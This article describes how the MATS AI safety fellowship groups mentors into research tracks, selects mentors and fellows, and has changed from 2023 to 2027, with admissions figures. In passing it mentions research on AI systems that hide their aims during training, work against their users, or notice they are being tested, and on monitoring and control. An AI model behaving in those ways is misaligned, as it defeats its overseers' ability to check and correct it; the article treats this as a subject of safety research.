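# The MATS research tracks: how an AI safety fellowship groups its mentors, and how the grouping has changed

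## What MATS is and what the tracks page is for

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers, called mentors, for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London. Participants, whom MATS now calls fellows, get a stipend, housing, meals, computing power and help from a research manager. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

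The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, traces MATS back to a $250,000 grant it made in 2019, when MATS was a side project of some students around the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort, or round of the fellowship, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the application data, so roughly one applicant in eighteen got an offer. MATS used to run two cohorts a year, in winter and summer, but moved to three with the autumn 2026 cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December. Winter 2027 runs from 19 January to 10 April.

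Ryan Kidd, a physicist by training, and Christian Smith co-founded MATS. Kidd is chief executive and president, and Smith is chief operating officer. A programme team chooses the fellows and mentors. MATS is an independent US charity; before 2024 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was its fiscal sponsor. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations for 2025 totalling about $20.9 million, of which about $20 million came from Coefficient Giving and its largest funding partner, the foundation Good Ventures. This matters to anyone who treats the fellowship as a picture of the field, because MATS may open a new track partly because one funder will pay for it and partly because researchers find the work urgent. Readers can't tell from a list of tracks how much each reason contributed.

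By MATS's own count, 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Coefficient Giving, citing MATS's numbers in March 2026, put the share at over 80%, presumably for a different group of alumni.

### From a mentor up to a track

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to understand AI models from their internal workings. He is also one of MATS's busiest mentors. The MATS page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, gives the number of fellows he has worked with as about 50 in one place and about 60 in another.

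A stream consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda and the fellows who work on it. Nanda's agenda is to identify what stands between AI today and a good outcome by the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), and then to pick out the problems that researchers can study on today's models. His page labels his research interests "Interpretability" and "AI Control and Monitoring" and gives his location as London.

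A track is a broad heading under which MATS groups streams. Nanda's stream is in the Empirical track. MATS's *Autumn 2026* defines a track as "a broad research area within MATS", which fits Empirical rather badly, since MATS writes on that track's own page that it "is defined by its methods rather than any single research agenda". Fellows in all its streams run machine-learning experiments. Nanda's fellows do this to find out why a model behaves as it does. In another Empirical stream, the AI Village, mentors and fellows watch what AI agents do when they pursue real-world goals together for long stretches with little human direction. Someone who joins Nanda in January will belong to the winter 2027 cohort, the Empirical track and the Nanda stream, but an outsider could guess their research topic only from the stream.

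Streams also differ greatly in size. The AI company Anthropic is listed as a single stream but has a coalition of mentors. Applicants fill in one application for all of them, hear the mentors pitch projects at the start of the programme, try some out for about a week, and get a project and a primary mentor from the second week on. MATS's *TAIGR* describes a stream on technical AI governance with one mentor, Stephen Casper of Harvard, who offers more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. MATS lists each as one stream, so the number of streams on a subject is a poor guide to how many people work on it.

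### The tracks page

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* shows all the tracks and their streams on one page. MATS overwrites the page for each cohort, and the version of 22 November 2026 covers winter 2027. Its seven headings are Founding and Field-Building, Empirical, Policy and Governance, Biosecurity, Strategy and Forecasting, Theory, and Systems Security. Each heading has a sentence or two of description, a link to the track's own page and a column of stream names. Some streams appear under more than one heading. Nanda's entry is only his name, so a reader who doesn't already know the field can't learn from it that he works on interpretability.

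The details are on each track's own page, which describes the research, the kind of person it suits and what fellows should have produced by the end, and then describes each stream. Research in the Policy and Governance track, for instance, includes standards and enforcement, comparisons of regulatory regimes, and the effect of AI on global power. MATS invites people with backgrounds in law, history or journalism, as well as computer science, to this track and expects them to produce policy memos, regulatory comments or academic papers.

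The stream pages give the most detail. Casper's lists project areas (the safety of models that anyone can download and modify, predicting AI incidents, ambiguities in AI laws), what he wants in a fellow, and how he and the fellow will choose a project. It also has four research-interest labels. One is "Adversarial Robustness and Safeguards", which most people would consider a machine learning topic, but only the Policy and Governance track lists his stream.

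These layers are not always consistent. The Empirical and Theory pages still list the autumn cohort's dates below the stream descriptions, and the Theory page includes a stream about trust in AI systems that is missing from the November list. MATS also uses the word "track" for the three career routes (Bridge, Anchor and Incubation) in its Residency, a separate program of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. Those tracks are unrelated to the seven research headings.

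MATS made the tracks page for applicants, who have to decide what to select on a form. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* examined the projects and streams of MATS and three other fellowships to see which research areas the field is directing new researchers toward. This is a reasonable approach, since mentors' time is scarce and every stream uses some of it. Garg assigned research themes to each stream instead of using the seven track headings, which would have been much less precise because they also serve to sort applicants.

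### What the choice of track decides for an applicant

MATS's *Winter 2027 applications are closed* describes a three-stage application process. Applicants picked one or more tracks in the first stage, a general application that closed on 6 September 2026. They also gave their background and the names of two referees, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Some tracks had one to three questions of their own, so choosing more tracks could mean a longer form.

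The application process differed by track at the second stage, in September. Applicants to Empirical first took one or two standardised assessments, which cover technical implementation and "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who did well enough could then choose and rank individual streams. In the other six tracks, everyone who had passed the first stage went straight to choosing streams. MATS describes Empirical as its largest track and the most common way into technical AI safety research, and its size probably explains the extra screening. Central screening is a recent change. According to *MATS fellow selection*, each stream reviewed its own applicants before summer 2026.

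An applicant may be able to apply to the same mentors through two tracks. Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali, who build mathematical theories of how neural networks learn, have a stream under both Empirical and Theory, and only Empirical has the standardised assessments.

After that, the track hardly mattered compared with the stream. Applicants answered questions from each stream they wanted to join. Their answers were usually brief, though some mentors asked for a research proposal. In the autumn round, MATS compared the process to applying to PhD supervisors and let applicants choose any number of streams within the tracks in which they had advanced. Someone who left out Theory at the beginning, for example, could not later apply to a stream listed only in that track.

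In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. A final matching combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own, and MATS scheduled the offers for early to mid-November.

The track also affects funding. Every winter 2027 fellow gets a stipend of $6,400 a month, but in its August announcement MATS offered a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks and up to $8,000 in non-technical ones. The autumn cohort had a single figure of $8,000. It isn't clear whether the budget depends on a fellow's track or stream, because MATS wrote "tracks" in the announcement's summary and "streams" in its list of benefits. This won't matter for most fellows, but it could for one of Casper's, who might need to run experiments on large models while in a policy track.

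### Four research areas

Much of the work at MATS falls into four areas that are older than the current tracks. In the winter 2027 tracks, interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control are mainly under Empirical, and agent foundations is under Theory.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A language model's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers produced by training, not from code written line by line, so even its developers cannot simply read off why it gave a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation they can hope for. Since mid-2024, Nanda has grown more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability and more optimistic about a pragmatic kind, which might try to explain why a model took one worrying action. The area also includes theoretical work. The Alignment Research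 Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley with a stream under Theory, looks for a systematic, mathematical way to explain what neural networks do.

Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave, especially where that could be dangerous. Ability and tendency need different tests because a model may be able to give dangerous scientific help but normally refuse, or may have modest abilities but use them in ways its developers did not intend. One Empirical stream studies dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science, while the AI Village is closer to studying tendencies. The intended readers of this work include company safety teams and governments, who have to treat reassuring results with some care because a test can miss an ability that the model has.

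Oversight and control is research on supervising and monitoring AI systems so that they stay safe to use even if nobody fully trusts them. Oversight research deals with the difficulty of checking a system's work. People can correct mistakes only if they can recognise them, and that gets harder as the work becomes too long or specialised for a human reviewer to follow. MATS counts "maintaining oversight of systems that outstrip human review" among the foundational challenges of AI safety in its description of the Residency. Control research assumes that a system might work against the people who use it, and studies whether an organisation could still get useful work from it without serious harm. Success at control would make it less urgent to know whether the system has good aims, but would not answer that question.

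Agent foundations is the mathematics and philosophy of agents, which are systems that pursue goals. MATS argues for this work on its Theory page by saying that larger versions of today's experiments may never settle some of the hardest questions about agency and trust. One stream studies when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to rely on another, an abstract version of the question of whether people can justifiably trust an AI. Another is based on the view that existing theories of intelligent agency deal poorly with multiple agents that model one another, merge or make threats. Researchers in this area often have to work out how to state a problem formally as well as how to solve it. MATS expects theoretical results to take longer than experimental ones, and expects many fellows to keep refining theirs after the programme ends. In earlier cohorts, agent foundations and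 some related subjects had their own track, called Agency.

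## Winter 2023-24 to summer 2025: tracks named after research topics

MATS's fifth cohort, in winter 2023-24, had 23 mentors and 63 fellows, then called scholars. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket et al., 2024), the staff's review of the cohort, lists the ten research agendas the mentors worked on.

Three of the ten agendas were kinds of interpretability, and none was about governance. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Concept-based interpretability looks inside a model for ideas a person would recognise, and developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training. The other seven agendas were agent foundations, cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together and avoid harmful conflict), deceptive alignment (models that behave well in training while hiding other aims), evaluating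 dangerous capabilities, provable AI safety, scalable oversight (supervising systems too advanced for human review) and understanding AI hacking.

### The plan to reduce interpretability's share

Interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations at the closing symposium and filled the first of its two days. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. In a comment under the retrospective, Kidd put 44% of the fellows in interpretability, 18% in evaluations and demonstrations, 17% in oversight and control, 8% in agent foundations and 3% in formal verification. Nanda took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept 10 for his stream in the main programme, which would be over a third of all the interpretability fellows.

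The mix had been different six months earlier. Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that in the summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. With so few mentors, a handful of people joining or leaving could change the shares a lot, and 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new.

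At the time, MATS's executives chose the mentors from expression-of-interest forms. They considered how much a research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it might open up a new approach, and how the researcher would otherwise spend the time. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that MATS would still do something useful if some agendas failed. One more interpretability stream was therefore worth less if they had already chosen several. Funding also affected their choices, because the size of a cohort depended partly on how much funders liked its mentors.

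The staff worried that MATS could accidentally steer which topics the whole field worked on. A cohort had about 60 fellows, and utilistrutil and colleagues put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. The comparison is rough, since the fellows were newcomers and not all of them would stay. Some would have entered the field anyway. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of fellows said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said the same with one. MATS probably influenced these fellows' choice of topic more than their choice of career.

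MATS planned to reduce mechanistic interpretability's share of the next cohort and increase the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It also planned to set up a board of senior researchers to advise on mentors, and to support mentors in governance. MATS wrote that it had "historically focused on technical research to the exclusion of governance", and it expected at least two technical governance mentors in summer 2024.

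Akash, a commenter working in AI policy, thought this was too slow. Akash argued that the fellows' interests resulted from MATS's own choice of mentors and fellows, so MATS could change them. The ERA fellowship, a similar programme, was going to have two-thirds of its fellows on governance and technical governance. Kidd answered that MATS couldn't find the mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the next two cohorts it contacted 25 people and received seven further expressions of interest, and by then it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. He thought other fellowships were already using most of the available people, and that MATS's association with AI alignment and the rationalist community in Berkeley might put some governance researchers off.

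If Kidd was right, the absence of governance from the ten agendas is little evidence of how important MATS thought it was. His argument is weaker for the following winter, when 15 governance researchers applied to be mentors and MATS accepted 6.

### Five topic tracks

By winter 2024-25 MATS had sorted its mentors into five tracks. MATS (2024) introduced each on its website with a question, in substance as follows:

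- Oversight & Control: how can researchers monitor and regulate AI systems so that they behave as intended, with as little loss of performance as possible?
- Interpretability: can researchers reverse-engineer neural networks, or find the structures inside them that correspond to goals or dangerous capabilities and alter those?
- Evaluations: can researchers test existing systems for capabilities such as sophisticated deception, to give policy and further technical work a foundation?
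- Governance & Strategy: what policies, standards and frameworks should guide the development, deployment and regulation of AI?
- Agency: how should researchers model ideal agents and their interactions, and how can some agents be aligned with others?

MATS now grouped the three interpretability agendas under one heading. The Agency track covered agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning (getting a system to learn what people want) and shard theory (an account of how training gives rise to values).

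The tracks overlapped, and MATS called them coarse-grained. Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety was an Evaluations mentor, but MATS's *AI Evaluations* page included his work on defences against jailbreaks and on representation engineering. Representation engineering involves reading and changing a model's internal states, so it could easily have gone under Interpretability. Casper was also an Evaluations mentor, but one of the subjects he offered was technical AI governance, and his stream is now under Policy and Governance. Nina Panickssery of Anthropic, an Interpretability mentor, also offered projects on adversarial robustness, according to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page.

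Putting a mentor in the wrong track did little harm, because candidates did not apply to tracks. In its call for the winter cohort, MATS told candidates to fill in a general application and then apply to particular mentors, and it kept this arrangement for summer 2025. The tracks helped people navigate the list of mentors and let MATS describe the cohort in a few numbers.

### How MATS chose the winter 2024-25 mentors

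MATS's planned advisory board became a panel of 12 advisors. Daniel Filan, the main author of MATS's account of the process, called the arrangement a "chain of trust" in which MATS selects advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so the arrangement was meant to let them rely on specialists while keeping some oversight at each stage.

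Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors. Together they asked for about 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have places for 80.

To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30 of them. Twelve were available, most of whom worked in more than one field. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations, five on governance, national security or information security, three on scalable oversight, and three on the subjects in the Agency track. Only one advisor worked on agent foundations.

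The advisors mostly rated applicants in their own areas. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, their confidence in the score, any conflict of interest, and written notes. The median applicant had four reviewers. Everyone had at least three except one late applicant, who had one.

MATS then averaged the scores, allowing for confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone with 7 or more. It also accepted some with scores between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its sample of advisors might still be biased. In neglected areas, it gave special attention to the specialists' scores. MATS had chosen the cut-offs with both quality and the 80 places in mind, so a larger budget could have lowered them.

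Finally, MATS divided the fellows among the mentors using the advisors' scores and recommended numbers. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from its research managers and from fellows. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered, so it gave more to others and brought in mentors from a waiting list. It also accepted one very prominent researcher who had expressed interest after the numbers should have been final. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows.

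The table gives MATS's counts for each track and the rates calculated from them. The applicant counts add up to 86, one fewer than MATS's total.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight & Control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
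| Governance & Strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate for mentors and the most fellows per mentor. MATS accepted exactly half of the mentor applicants in the other four tracks, and at that rate it would have had 12 interpretability mentors instead of 7. Those 7 took on 18 fellows, but would have taken on 13 at the other tracks' average of about 1.9 per mentor.

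The two measures differ because the acceptance rate depended on how many people applied, while group size depended on how many fellows MATS was willing to give each accepted mentor and how many that mentor wanted. Interpretability had by far the most applicants. Strict selection would tend to leave mentors with high scores and long experience, who are the natural choice for larger groups. Nanda, for instance, was one of the seven and had supervised ten fellows the winter before.

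The share of fellows in each track is probably the best guide to MATS's priorities, since MATS had to ration places for fellows. Interpretability had 23% of fellows, about half the 44% Kidd gave for the previous winter. Oversight & Control was now the largest track, with 31%. So the cohort changed in the direction the staff had announced.

MATS didn't publish the scores by track, so it is harder to tell how much of the change was deliberate. The interpretability applicants may have had lower scores, or MATS may have passed over some who scored between 5 and 7 because it already had enough people in the area. A shortage of sympathetic reviewers seems a less likely reason, since half of the advisors worked on interpretability.

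Governance did worse on group size than on acceptance, with 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the fellows. The advisors may have recommended small groups, or the mentors may have wanted them, but the published figures don't show which.

### The dispute over naming the advisors

MATS published this information so that funders and collaborators could trust the process without seeing what any advisor had written about any applicant. One commenter replied that the figures were no use for this, because knowing that some advisors had worked at a leading AI company, or were interested in AI control, revealed very little about whether their judgement was good. The commenter argued that an outsider could not audit a chain of trust from such totals, and that MATS should either be much more specific or, preferably, name the advisors so that particular people could be held accountable.

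MATS answered that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest because they don't have to fear reprisals, and everyone else depends on the integrity of the editors, who in this case were the MATS team and its main funders. It said that a list of names without scores might be enough, and that it would ask the advisors. The commenter suggested letting advisors opt in, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had done with its recommenders. The commenter also disputed the comparison, because anonymous peer review is fairly recent in the history of science and, in the commenter's view, has no great record.

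MATS later named ten of the twelve. The other two had asked not to be named.

Five of the ten advisors were also mentors in the same cohort: Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez in Oversight & Control, Nanda and Lee Sharkey in Interpretability, and Marius Hobbhahn in Evaluations. The rest were Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond and Alex Lawsen. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS wrote that it took these into account. The only example it gave was ignoring scores that advisors gave themselves. An advisor who is also a mentor still has an interest in how many of the 80 places go to other people in the same field, and may have worked with several of them. In a field this small, good judges without such ties would be hard to find, and having several reviewers for each applicant limits the influence of any one reviewer.

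The commenter was right that names are more useful than totals. With the list, outsiders can at least see who had a stake in the result. They still can't do an audit, because they can't compare the scores with the decisions.

### Summer 2025 and the Security track

For summer 2025 MATS kept the ten named advisors and added five: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Clifton and Oesterheld had both been MATS mentors, and both work on cooperation between AI systems, a subject only two members of the first panel covered. Applications from prospective mentors rose from 87 to 115. The cohort had 57 mentors and 98 fellows.

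It also had a sixth track, which MATS (2025) called Security in its list of the cohort's projects. MATS justified the track on its website in July 2025 by arguing that more capable AI systems will be more attractive to thieves and better at breaking through security. The track covered how developers can keep control of the weights of valuable models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), and how AI can improve cybersecurity instead of making it worse. A later MATS page about the cohort mentions an "established five-track structure", which is probably a slip, since both the website and the project list from that summer have six.

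Seven mentors on the list have projects in Security: Mauricio Baker, Nicholas Carlini, Alan Chan, Gabriel Kulp, Lisa Thiergart, Florian Tramèr and Keri Warr. Warr's fellow worked on detecting stolen weights in a model's ordinary outgoing traffic, and on compressing that traffic so that a cap on outgoing data would be a better defence. Kulp's fellow studied whether someone could learn about a model's activity from the power use and electromagnetic emissions of its chips. One of Tramèr's fellows used language models to match AI company employees to their accounts on the forum Hacker News, and found 71 such accounts among 3,403 employees.

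Security was not entirely new to MATS. Understanding AI hacking had been one of the ten agendas, and Thiergart had been a Governance & Strategy mentor the winter before. Her Security project was on technical standards that would let AI companies quickly adopt protection against attacks by nation states. Baker had one project in each of the two tracks, both about verifying what AI developers do with their computing power. Some of the Security track was therefore governance work under a new name, though the work on hardware attacks and defences against theft did not clearly fit any of the earlier tracks.

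The project list has 71 research posters: 21 in Oversight & Control, 14 in Evaluations, 11 in Interpretability, 9 in Agency, 8 in Governance & Strategy, and 8 in Security. Interpretability's share was 15%, compared with 52% of the presentations a year and a half earlier. The real fall was probably smaller, because the 52% covered every presentation that featured interpretability, whereas each poster had only one track. Some posters in other tracks also used interpretability methods. One in Evaluations, for example, used probes and activation steering (reading and altering a model's internal states) to study how the model represents itself.

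By this time MATS was labelling projects separately from their mentors. Fellows working with Joe Benton, a mentor from Anthropic, had posters in Evaluations, Interpretability and Oversight & Control. All of them were running experiments on language models. A year later, MATS merged most of the topic tracks into one for empirical work.

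## Summer 2026: tracks named after methods

For summer 2026, MATS sorted its streams into five tracks: Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, and Compute Infrastructure. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* stores a copy of the programme page from 20 March 2026, where the tracks appear as filters above the list of streams. Elsewhere on that page, MATS called the Compute Infrastructure track "compute governance".

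Only the Empirical and Theory tracks are named after methods. The other three are named after subjects, although separating Technical Governance from Policy and Strategy also tends to separate people by training.

The winter 2026 cohort may already have had these tracks. In July 2025, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* showed the first list of winter 2026 mentors beside the six topic tracks, but under the heading "Summer 2025 Tracks". By December 2025, MATS's *Keri Warr* had the label "Security, Compute Infrastructure". Warr was on the winter list, but summer applications opened on 16 December, so the label could belong to either cohort. MATS reuses text between its pages about past cohorts, so they aren't reliable evidence of which tracks a cohort used. Its summer 2024 page lists the five tracks of summer 2026, and its summer 2026 page now lists the seven tracks that came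 later. Summer 2026 is therefore the first cohort known to have used the five tracks.

### Where the topic tracks went

MATS did not publish a guide matching the old tracks to the new ones, so the table is reconstructed from stream lists and track descriptions.

| Summer 2025 track | Main place in summer 2026 | Likely exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight & Control | Empirical | |
| Evaluations | Empirical | |
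| Interpretability | Empirical | Mathematical work, in Theory |
| Governance & Strategy | Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance | |
| Agency | Theory | Streams that ran experiments |
| Security | Compute Infrastructure | Two streams in Empirical |

The best evidence on what the Empirical track covers comes from *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis of the application data. One of its 31 write-ups, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, sorts 34 Empirical streams by topic. Thirteen were on control and oversight, 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else. One stream counted twice because it covered both interpretability and control, so 31 of the 34 belonged to the three topics that MATS had merged. Some of the sorting is debatable (a stream on biological risk, security and safeguards went under evaluations), and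 it leaves out Nanda's stream. But it agrees with *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a later version of MATS's home page, which describes Empirical as covering control, interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations.

The three topics also kept roughly their old proportions. Of the summer 2025 posters in these topics, 46% were in Oversight & Control, 30% in Evaluations and 24% in Interpretability. For the 2026 streams, the shares are about 41%, 34% and 25%, in the same order. Posters and streams are different units, so the comparison is only approximate, but there is no sign in these numbers that MATS merged the tracks to shrink one of the topics.

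There is less evidence about the other tracks. MATS now puts agent foundations and "mechanistic interpretability theory" under Theory, and probably did in summer 2026 too. Researchers can study some of the old Agency track's other subjects, such as cooperative AI, by experiment. In Security, Warr's stream covered preventing the theft of model weights, securing computing clusters and detecting insider threats, much the same work as the Security track did in 2025.

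### From review by streams to central review

MATS changed its admissions over the same period. In summer 2025, mentors still reviewed their own applicants, and *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) advised candidates that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones.

MATS added some central review on top of this for winter 2026, according to *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis. The central review was probably modest, since MATS had told applicants in July 2025 that mentors would mainly judge the answers written for their own streams, and that coding tests and interviews would differ by stream.

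In summer 2026, MATS screened all applicants before the streams reviewed any of them. *Applying to MATS* (2026), a post from that January, said that the general form now took most people one to two hours and that applicants would hear about the first stage by the end of the month. Further tests and interviews would depend on their streams. MATS's *Systems Security* has since referred to "a centralized review period", and MATS calls the second stage for winter 2027 "Central evaluations". MATS itself therefore confirms that review has become more centralized, but the detailed account of summer 2026 comes only from the unsigned analysis.

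Nanda's stream was an exception. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), its applications closed on 23 December, almost four weeks before the general deadline. About 32 people were to join a five-week online exploration phase in February and March, and some would then continue into the main programme.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, also unsigned, tracks the summer 2026 applicants. A language model first removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of 2,203 people. Language models then graded the remaining applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to choose streams. The analyst's summary gives "about 600" for this step, but that figure seems to cover only Empirical, since 638 of the 804 picked that track. The streams invited 519 people to a work test or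 otherwise considered them further, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The largest cut came at the second stage, when MATS rejected 1,187 applicants before any stream had reviewed them. A year earlier, each of them could have applied directly to a mentor. Mentors still made the final choice in summer 2026, but MATS had already narrowed the pool by almost two-thirds.

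| Track picked | Applied | Chose streams | Ranked by a stream | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7 |

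Applicants picked 1.6 tracks on average and count once in each one, so the rows overlap. People who had picked Empirical received 85% of the offers, but some of those offers will have come from streams in other tracks, so the table doesn't show how many places each track had.

People who picked Compute Infrastructure had lower success rates than those who picked Empirical at every stage, and those who picked Theory had higher rates only when the streams drew up their rankings. The numbers are more reliable than the analyst's commentary, which wrongly describes both tracks as having better success rates than Empirical at most stages.

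### Did central review lead to the new tracks?

MATS has not said why it regrouped its streams, and *Applying to MATS* announced the shorter form without explaining the tracks. The change in admissions suggests one explanation, though this is only an inference. When mentors reviewed applications themselves, tracks did little except help people browse. Once MATS was screening applicants itself, it needed to group applicants it could judge by a common standard. Interpretability, evaluations and control all need people who can write code and run experiments on models, so one assessment could serve all three, but it would make little sense for a lawyer applying to a policy stream.

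The applicants' choices support this. Of the 804 people who reached stream selection, 699 applied to at least one evaluations stream, 627 to at least one in control and oversight, and 604 to at least one in interpretability, so at least 322 people applied to all three. With separate topic tracks, MATS would have screened many of the same people three times for similar skills. The new process may have caused some of this overlap, since MATS had once encouraged people to concentrate on a few strong applications.

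Growth gave MATS another reason to screen centrally. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned analysis, reports that completed applications rose by 48% from winter 2024-25 to winter 2026 (878 to 1,296) and by 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026 (1,454 to 2,210). MATS can't have known the summer 2026 total when it designed that cohort's process, and the shorter form may have contributed to it. But MATS was also planning for 100 mentors, up from 57 the summer before, and having each of them run a separate admissions process would have duplicated a lot of work.

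The weak point in the explanation is that mentors in the Empirical track did not all look for the same skills. MATS gave Empirical applicants a combined score based on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics counted for only 7% of the total. Topic still mattered somewhat, because MATS reduced the research score by up to 40% if an applicant's experience was far from the streams they were interested in.

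The analyst then tested which of these skills predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant. Mathematics was the best predictor in interpretability, where a score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds of being ranked, holding the other scores equal. Software engineering and soft skills were the best predictors in control and oversight. In evaluations, no skill predicted much, and applicants with higher soft-skills scores were somewhat less likely to be ranked. These estimates are imprecise, since each rests on about 330 applicants, of whom at most 60 were ranked, and the scores overlap. Still, a good mathematician with average engineering skills could have been rejected centrally even though an interpretability mentor might have wanted them. The analyst recommended giving mentors a topic-specific score alongside the general one in the next round.

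Shared screening explains why MATS could combine the three topics better than it explains why they belong together. It also does little to explain why Compute Infrastructure remained a track named after a subject. MATS may have found the old topics too hard to separate, as it had in summer 2025, when posters by Benton's fellows were spread across three tracks.

There is only weak evidence on whether central review led to better fellows. Mentors rated the winter 2026 fellows 7.5 out of 10 on average, up from 7.2 for the summer 2025 fellows, and the share scoring at least 8 rose from 25% to 40%. But the mentors and the rating forms had also changed. The analysis dates from May 2026, before mentors had rated anyone chosen by the full central process.

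### Topics as labels on mentors' pages

The old topics remain as research-area labels on the mentors' pages, where one person can have several. Nanda, for instance, has labels for both interpretability and control. His fellows may study a model's internals in depth or use what he calls "simpler black box methods", which don't look inside the model. One is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and edit it to see what changes. He also suggests using interpretability to stop models from realising that they are being tested, which would improve evaluations. With single-topic tracks, that work would have had to go under either interpretability or evaluations.

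The stream run by Lee Sharkey, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is also labelled "Interpretability" but is much narrower. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, it works on reverse-engineering neural networks, mainly with stochastic parameter decomposition, a technique that breaks a network down into simpler parts. Every project should at least draw on ideas from that technique. An applicant who wanted to use whatever tool worked would suit Nanda's stream better, but could not tell this from the track or the label.

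Sharkey also has the label "Technical AI Governance", although his stream description contains no governance work. The labels seem to describe the mentor as much as the projects on offer. MATS's *Richard Ngo* page is another example. It describes highly abstract work on agents that form coalitions and change their values, which would once have gone under Agency and now has the label "Agent Foundations". Ngo also has the labels "Forecasting and Strategy" and "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics", which fit his past role on OpenAI's governance team better than they fit the stream.

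The labels overlap most at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. On MATS's *Transluce* page, the lab's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, has labels for interpretability, control, evaluations, forecasting and "Misalignment Science". The stream's projects include tools that interpret models and draw out particular behaviours, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

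## Autumn 2026 and winter 2027: seven tracks

MATS replaced the five summer tracks with seven for the autumn 2026 cohort, and kept those seven for winter 2027. MATS presented two of them as new in its autumn announcement: Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. It didn't explain what happened to the summer tracks, but most are easy to trace from the descriptions. Empirical and Theory stayed. Policy and Strategy became two tracks, one for Policy and Governance and one for Strategy and Forecasting. Most of Compute Infrastructure went into Systems Security.

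Technical Governance is harder to trace because its subject is now split between two tracks. MATS includes "the technical systems that make governance enforceable" in Policy and Governance, but puts the hardware and software needed to enforce export controls in Systems Security. Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman now run a stream that MATS lists under both. Baker's summer 2025 projects on verifying the use of computing power also fell into two tracks.

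### Empirical and Theory

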